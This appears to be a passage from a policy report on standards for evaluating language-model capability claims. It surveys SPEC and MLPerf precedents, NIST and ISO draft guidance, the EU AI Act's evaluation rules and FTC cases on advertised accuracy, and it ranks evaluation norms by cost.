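The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium, was formed in 1988 to replace misleading claims about processor speed. Its processor benchmarks have a "base" score, for which a vendor must use the same compiler settings for all programs in a given language, and an optional "peak" score, for which it can tune each program separately. AI evaluators face a similar choice between testing all models under identical conditions and testing each model under the conditions that suit it best. They could report both scores under separate names.

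SPEC also withdraws results after publication. In 2024 it marked more than 2,600 results for Intel processors as non-compliant because Intel's compiler included an optimisation based on prior knowledge of one test program. This resembles contamination, since the improvement depended on knowledge of the test and would help few other programs. SPEC could act because it had a rule against such optimisation, a public database of results and the authority to change entries in it.

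#### MLPerf

MLPerf has benchmarked AI hardware since 2018. Companies such as NVIDIA, Google and Intel submit results on how fast their systems train or run AI models. In the closed division, every company uses an equivalent model, while the open division allows more changes. Companies review each other's submissions before publication, and MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, restricts how they can advertise the results. Because training time varies by chance, MLPerf times several runs, drops the fastest and slowest, and averages the rest.

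MLPerf sets a required level of accuracy and measures how long a system takes to reach it, or how quickly a model runs while maintaining it. Both measurements rely on the second, a unit with an agreed definition, so MLPerf avoids the hardest problem in judging language models, which is determining whether a model has an ability such as reasoning.

### Why language-model developers have no equivalent

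Language models differ from databases and processors in ways that make a consortium harder to build. AI companies may also be unwilling to accept common rules, though at least one major developer, Google, has accepted them for hardware by participating in MLPerf.

Banks broadly agreed on what a transaction was, but buyers of language models want help with everything from law to software, and companies disagree even about whether a programming benchmark measures coding or reasoning. NIST rejected the idea of one measure for all AI in *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021). These differences are a good reason not to build a single test of intelligence, but a consortium could start with a narrow task, as the Transaction Processing Performance Council did.

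Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A language model that has seen the answers to a test can repeat them, whereas a database system still has to process the workload even if its vendor knows it in advance. The test items therefore have to stay private, and a neutral body has to run the test. NIST has hosted evaluations since the late 1960s, starting with fingerprint systems, and has tested some AI systems on data it withheld from the developers. But developers of closed models would have to let such a body test the exact version they sell, and disclose settings and costs that they may regard as trade secrets.

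Ownership of the benchmark's name probably matters too. The TPC, SPEC and MLCommons control their tests and decide what counts as an official result. Academics usually release language-model benchmarks for anyone to use. If a company runs half of one with a different prompt and advertises the score, the creators have little power to stop it. Future creators could reserve an "official" label for results that follow their rules, without restricting other uses of the test.

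Finally, leading developers may gain little from an agreement. The TPC's founders were losing time and credibility in disputes over incompatible numbers, but a language-model company can choose a favourable benchmark, and customers can often try the product cheaply. Artificial Analysis and other outside testers provide some comparisons without the companies' consent, which reduces the demand for a consortium. This explanation is plausible, but no direct evidence shows how much each factor matters.

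AILuminate shows that part of this approach can work for language models. MLCommons designed common hazard categories and a common grading method for it. However, the benchmark covers safety, so companies still make their own capability claims. Its use of LLM judges also made grading uncertain. According to Messing, MLCommons replaced its original group of judges with a single evaluator that always gives the same response the same grade. That makes grading repeatable, though not necessarily correct.

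### The norms ranked by cost

No study has compared these norms with each other, so the ranking below, from cheapest to most expensive, is the author's assessment. It assumes an organisation that already has a benchmark and a model to test.

| Norm | Likely cost | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the measurand and intended use | A few hours | Treating a score as evidence for a different claim |
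| 2. Preregister the protocol and analysis | A few hours | Choosing the best run or analysis after seeing the results |
| 3. Complete a reporting checklist | Hours to days, plus a reviewer's time | Leaving out settings or failed runs that change the meaning of a score |
| 4. Run a reference model first | One extra test run | Blaming a model for a fault in the set-up |
| 5. Make an uncertainty budget | A pilot study with several prompts or judges | Mistaking differences in judging or set-up for differences between models |
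| 6. Compare results with another laboratory | Two full tests and shared debugging | Systematic errors that one evaluator cannot see |
| 7. Validate the score for its stated use | Weeks or months of expert work | Relying on a score that does not predict the outcome |
| 8. Accredit the laboratory | Regular fees and assessments | Incompetent or inconsistent testing |
| 9. Form a consortium with audits | Years of negotiation and permanent staff | Incomparable results and misleading advertisements across an industry |

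The first four norms take so little effort that almost any evaluator could adopt them now. Defining the measurand should come first because the other norms depend on it. Preregistration and checklists prevent fewer problems than their popularity suggests when nobody checks them. An evaluator with limited time might therefore do better to run a reference model, which can expose a fault even if no outsider reads the report.

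Among the norms that take the most work, validation for a stated use prevents the most serious error, which is buying a model that is excellent at the benchmark and poor at the job. A company could make that error even if all the other norms worked perfectly. The software company can do this validation for its own bug reports in a few weeks. A developer that advertises "reasoning" to millions of customers would need much more evidence, because it has not said what they will use the model for.

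## The guidance and rules now on offer, and whom they bind

Developers can find plenty of official advice on gathering such evidence, but almost all of it is voluntary. Since late 2025, the US government, an international network of AI institutes and the main standards bodies have published or drafted documents on testing AI. The binding rules come from EU law and consumer-protection law. EU law requires sound evaluations of the most powerful models, but only to assess serious risks. Consumer-protection law forbids companies from advertising abilities they cannot substantiate, but does not specify how to run a benchmark.

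### NIST's draft and its practices on claims

The nearest thing to a general standard is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It wrote the document for technical staff who evaluate AI, whether they work for a developer, a buyer or an outside tester. The nine practices fall into three stages:

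- **Objectives and benchmarks:** define what the evaluation is for (practice 1.1) and select benchmarks that suit it (1.2).
- **Running the test:** design the protocol, write the code, run the test while tracking the results, and debug it (2.1 to 2.4).
- **Analysis and reporting:** analyse the results statistically (3.1), share the details and data (3.2) and report qualified claims (3.3).

Princeton University's comment on the draft describes the last stage in some detail. Under practice 3.1, evaluators should account for chance in both the model's choice of words and the choice of test items. NIST also warns there that an analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and test environment. An evaluator who used only one prompt can therefore give an interval for model A's score, but should add that the interval does not cover the choice of prompt. NIST's later paper on statistical models,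 AI 800-3, gives the mathematics.

Under practice 3.2, evaluators should consider publishing item-level results as well as averages. NIST also suggests releasing transcripts, but labels this an "emerging" practice, meaning one that is not yet well established. Practice 3.3 covers the wording of claims. A developer that followed it could still announce a score of 88% on GPQA, but would have to qualify or drop the phrase "graduate-level reasoning".

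NIST does not appear to have finished the document. Its list of updates on AI testing work included no final version in early December 2026, eight months after comments closed.

The centre that wrote the draft has changed its name twice, which makes its work harder to find. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the president ordered federal agencies in September to replace "AI" with "SI". The new name does not mean the centre now works only on superhuman systems.

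It doesn't give the centre more power either. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, mentions voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers. It also gives the centre the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so the centre is unlikely to make its own guidance compulsory.

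### An international document that stops before the claim

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based much of its guidance of 24 July 2026 on NIST's draft and added advice for outside evaluators, such as the three-way split of test items. In *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources recommends the guidance to organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. Like NIST's draft, the guidance is purely advisory.

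Its narrow scope leaves out tests of agents, the construction of new tests, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people. For agents, the Network refers readers to other work, including the Princeton study of reliability and the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, though it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too. The omission of agent tests is a serious limitation for the software company, whose bug-fixing model is an agent.

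The Network also excluded the interpretation of results, which matters more for capability claims. Suppose an evaluator follows the guidance perfectly with GPQA. They define the construct, tune the prompt on separate questions, run every question several times, check the transcripts and report 88% with a confidence interval. They then write that model A "has graduate-level scientific ability". The guidance advises evaluators to define the construct and justify the benchmark's relevance to it, but it contains no procedure for deciding whether 88% is enough for this claim or what other evidence the claim needs.

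The disputes over Llama 4 and o3 were about what the scores meant, so better test procedures would not have prevented them. The exclusion is still understandable, since ten governments can probably agree more easily on how to run a test than on what "reasoning" means.

The Network describes preregistration as best practice, but only in the document's glossary, and does not include it among the steps evaluators should follow.

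### Tailored assessments and blind tests

NIST has also started work on questions that a benchmark cannot answer. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released on 7 August and open for comment until 6 October, sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The assessment consists of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to whatever the organisation wants to measure. The software company's events might be a set of old bugs, a blind review by its maintainers and a month's trial at work.

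This flexibility suits a buyer, who needs to know whether a model will do one job. It is little help to a reader comparing two developers, because each could design a different assessment and pass its own.

NIST's blind-testing programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), tests volunteers' models in a closed environment on data that their developers have not seen, according to its plan (NIST, 2026). NIST's 27 July announcement says that every model gets the same data and metrics, so the results are comparable, and that nobody can train on the test. The programme began with three tasks.

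This gives developers something close to the neutral evaluator that language-model testing no longer has. But a developer that expects a poor result can choose not to take part. NIST will publish the results with unusually plain warnings that readers should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and that a result is not an endorsement. In a separate programme on generative AI, NIST is stricter about publicity and forbids participants to use its name in advertising. That rule applies only to companies that choose to take part.

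The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift, which is how much better people do a task when they have access to a model. It appeared on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift studies can support claims about what people achieve with a model, which a benchmark of the model alone can't support.

### Standards still being written

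The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are writing a series of documents on AI testing, numbered 42119. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) is available for 159 Swiss francs. It applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI and helps testers choose methods according to a system's risks. Part 3, on verification and validation, was still a final draft in its 2026 edition (ISO, 2026). In early 2026, a separate ISO report on benchmarking the quality of AI systems was in the last stage before publication.

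Part 8 is the most relevant to language models because it covers systems that take text prompts and produce text. Its planned content includes how to analyse and interpret results, which the Network left out. By mid-2026 a working group had prepared a draft, but ISO still listed the document as an approved work item, an early stage. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that Singapore proposed Part 8 and that the responsible committee considered it in April, at a meeting of more than 35 national bodies. That is far broader support than any single agency's guidance has, though so many participants may slow the work down.

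People who make benchmarks are helping to write the rules for benchmarking. MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate and MLPerf, contributes to Part 8 and reports that Part 3 cites its benchmarks as examples. Such groups know the practical problems best, but they also gain if a standard favours their way of working.

NIST is contributing its ideas to ISO through "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it gives to standards bodies. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) proposes one for the documents that companies publish about their AI systems. It uses "shall", as standards do, but only to define what a company must do if it wants to claim conformity. Another zero draft will cover testing. In its outline, NIST said it planned only a general framework because methods are changing too fast for detailed prescriptions. The resulting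 standard would probably not specify how many runs or items a claim requires.

An ISO document is voluntary, but it can become binding if a law refers to it or a customer writes it into a contract.

Outside evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, through an association called the AI Evaluator Forum. It deals mainly with the conditions of an evaluation, such as whether the evaluator was independent and had enough access and resources. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped to write AEF-1 and has adopted it. It explains how it meets each requirement, for example by testing a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release. This would have helped with o3, where customers got a different model from the one that earned the headline score. The standard covers only the evaluator's work, so a developer can still summarise that work badly in an advertisement.

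### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act is the main exception to the pattern of voluntary guidance. It applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based, and has extra rules for models with "systemic risk". A model normally falls into this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

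The difficulty is that hardly any standardised protocols exist. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is meant to fill this gap until formal European standards are ready. Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter, as the Network notes, requires evaluations to have three properties:

- **Internal validity:** the result reflects the model's behaviour in the test, and not a flaw in the method. A leaked answer or a broken scoring program would violate this.
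- **External validity:** the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- **Reproducibility:** other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The appendix also requires strong elicitation, so that a developer cannot call a model harmless after a half-hearted test. Developers must normally use independent outside evaluators as well, though there are exceptions, such as when they search and find nobody qualified. The Code requires "appropriate" access for these evaluators but does not specify what counts as appropriate.

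A company can choose whether to sign the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. A company that has not signed must still comply and show in some other way that its evaluations are adequate.

These rules are demanding but apply to only a small share of capability claims. They cover evaluations of systemic risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. A developer needs valid evidence to report to the Commission that its model lacks such an ability, but Appendix 3 does not apply if it announces on its website that the same model has "graduate-level reasoning". The rules do not bind smaller developers or companies that only use a model, like the software company.

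### Claims in advertising

Announcements and advertisements come under consumer-protection law, which predates AI. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims. Under a policy from the 1980s, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If the company advertises that tests support the claim, it must have at least the evidence it mentions. It is also responsible for what a reasonable customer would take the advertisement to mean, even if every word is literally true.

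The FTC's case against Workado is the closest to a dispute about a benchmark score. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Guessing would score 50% on a test in which half the texts were AI-written. According to the FTC, the tool's model was trained to classify only academic writing, but Workado sold it for much wider use. The advertisement would have been misleading even if the tool was accurate on academic essays.

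The FTC made the settlement final in August 2025. Workado may now advertise the accuracy of its detection tools only if it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The settlement also required it to keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance.

Two other cases involved claims similar to the broader ones made about AI models. DoNotPay called its product a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product's output matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claim that its facial-recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The manager who wants to announce that model A repairs software "as well as a professional programmer" would have a similar problem, because their own company's test contradicts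 the claim.

European law is similar. Authorities in EU countries can require a trader to prove a factual claim made to consumers, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader does not. EU rules on comparative advertising also require comparisons with a competitor to be objective and to use relevant features that others can verify. A developer might struggle to meet these requirements if it advertises its model as better than a rival's on a benchmark that nobody else can run.

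Consumer law is still a weak check on benchmark claims. Authorities usually act after the advertisement has appeared, and each settlement binds only the company that signed it. Enforcement priorities also change. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, although that case did not concern accuracy. A vague boast such as "our smartest model yet" is harder to challenge than "98% accurate", so a company may be legally safer if it says less about its evidence. The law also does not specify how much evidence a claim of "strong reasoning" needs.

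Voluntary guidance might eventually help with that last problem. When the FTC judges whether a company had a reasonable basis for a claim, it considers, among other factors, how much evidence experts in the field would expect. If most experts came to accept NIST's practices, a company that ignored those practices might find its claims harder to defend. This is only a possibility, since no well-known case has yet depended on a language-model benchmark.

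### Where the documents agree and conflict

| Document | Issuer | Date and status | Scope | Whom it binds | Treatment of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | NIST | Draft, January 2026 | Automated benchmarks | Nobody | Practice 3.3 on qualified claims |
| Best practice for automated evaluation | International Network | Published July 2026 | Automated tests of models, without agents | Nobody | Leaves out interpretation |
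| TEVV-Athlon | NIST | Draft, August 2026 | Tailored assessments of any AI system | Nobody | Relates results to an organisation's own goals |
| AITE | NIST | Running since July 2026 | Tests on hidden data | Volunteers, by agreement | Warns against generalising |
| Uplift practices | NIST | Draft, November 2026 | How much AI helps people | Nobody | Concerns evidence about people using AI |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | ISO | Early draft, mid-2026 | Generative AI that answers in text | Nobody, unless a law or contract cites it | Will cover interpretation |
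| AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum | In use, 2026 | Conditions of outside evaluations | Evaluators that adopt it | Independence and transparency |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | European Commission | Published July 2025 | Evaluations of systemic risk | Signatories, with the AI Act behind it | Validity and reproducibility of risk evidence |
| US advertising law | FTC | In force | Advertising of any product | Companies that advertise to US customers | Reasonable basis before the claim |

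NIST and the Network agree on the basic procedure, which is to define what the test measures, write down the settings, check the scoring, and report the uncertainty. Canada's ISED describes its advice on disclosure as consistent with both, so an evaluator can follow all three without contradiction. The agreement is not independent confirmation, because the Network started from NIST's draft and the United States and Canada are both members of the Network.

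Even so, the vocabulary differs. NIST uses "performance optimization" for what the Network calls "capability elicitation", and the Network uses "evaluation" for what most people call a benchmark. A reader comparing two reports may need to check the definitions first.

A more substantial conflict is between openness and secrecy. NIST's practice 3.2 encourages evaluators to publish item-level results and transcripts, but its blind-testing programme works only if the items stay hidden, so evaluators cannot use the same items for both at once.

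The documents also call for different scores. The EU Code requires developers to look for the most a model can do, whereas an advertisement should describe what a customer will normally get. If a model solves a task in one of 50 attempts, a risk report should treat the ability as present, but an advertisement claiming that the model "can do" the task would mislead most buyers. A developer could therefore comply fully with Appendix 3 and still misuse the same result in its marketing.

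The largest gap is between the detailed guidance and the enforceable law. NIST's practice on qualified claims is voluntary, and the FTC, which does have enforcement power, has no technical rules for benchmarks. No authority checks public claims about a model's general ability before they appear, or routinely checks them afterwards.

### What the critics want changed

The Princeton University researchers mainly object that NIST's draft concentrates on how often a model succeeds and doesn't adequately cover how dependably it does so. They want NIST to make the reliability measures described earlier, such as consistency between runs, a standard objective. NIST already names "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI in its general framework for AI risk, so it would find it hard to argue that reliability is a side issue.

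They also found that errors in an answer key distort some reliability measures more than they distort accuracy. If an agent confidently solves a task but is marked wrong, it looks overconfident as well as inaccurate. Evaluators who add these measures therefore have to check their items more carefully.

Small evaluators would struggle to pay for all this. Suppose one can afford 1,000 runs of model A, which, as in the earlier example, always solves about three-quarters of the items and is inconsistent on a fifth. Spending the runs on 1,000 different items gives a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Running 200 items five times each shows which items the model solves only some of the time, but raises the standard error to 2.1 points. Tests with reworded prompts and faulty tools would add to the cost. Princeton's proposal is right for an agent that will work without supervision, but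 too expensive to require for every comparison of two models.

The Network says it does not know which steps evaluators with little money should put first, or whether a cheaper version of a test would still count as good practice. Its members have begun to offer answers. According to UK AISI, the French institute INESIA advises evaluators to start by asking which decision the result will inform. For example, if the software company's programmers will review every fix anyway, the company can spend less on measuring consistency and more on finding out how many fixes they accept.

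Others object that technical staff alone should not decide what to measure. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil-society groups describe trying out the draft on models that recommend houses to buyers, to see whether the models steered people of different races towards different areas. They concluded that the most important choices came in the first stage, when evaluators decide what to test, and that a well-run evaluation could miss discrimination completely if nobody had planned to look for it. Manual checks also found invented answers and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed.

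NFHA wants legal and compliance staff involved from the start, results broken down by protected group, and stricter standards for uses such as housing, lending and hiring. The breakdown is especially relevant to capability claims because an overall score can hide differences between groups. If a model is right for 95% of one group and 75% of another equally large group, its overall accuracy of 85% describes neither group. NFHA's letter also repeatedly asks NIST to "require" things, but NIST's document is voluntary. Only a regulator or a customer could enforce the stricter standards.

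The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) argues that practice 3.3 helps evaluators communicate with other specialists but neglects readers without technical training, such as insurers, who have started using evaluation results to price cover for companies that run AI systems. An insurer may not know what a confidence interval leaves out. The draft also lacks advice on when to repeat a test after a model changes, and on what differs when a result decides whether a product gets a certificate.

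The Box Commons promotes certificates for AI agents, so it has an interest in that last point. Its objection about readers is still convincing. Practice 3.3 could easily include a short, plain statement of what the evaluators did and did not test and how wrong the score could be.

### Signs of adoption

Most of the evidence that anyone uses these documents comes from people who helped write them or belong to related bodies. The Network built on NIST's draft, ISED aligned its advice with both, and SecureBio follows a standard it co-wrote. NFHA's housing test is a more independent example, because NFHA applied NIST's draft to a real question and reported where the draft fell short.

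There is no good evidence yet that the guidance has changed what developers announce. The counts by Baack and colleagues cover 2025, before almost all of the guidance existed, and nobody has repeated them. Some reporting has improved, as when Anthropic put scores with different safeguards side by side, but the company may have had reasons other than the guidance. A NIST report sketches how to test whether an AI standard achieves its goals, and it would be worth testing this guidance that way. Medical journals' experience with checklists suggests that publishing good guidance is not enough to change practice.

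Government purchasing may have more effect. NIST's centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for US agencies, to help evaluate AI models during federal procurement. NIST's list of updates doesn't mention any requirement that suppliers follow AI 800-2. But an agency could write the document's practices into a contract, and a developer that wanted the sale would then have to report its test settings and the uncertainty in its results, and qualify its claim.
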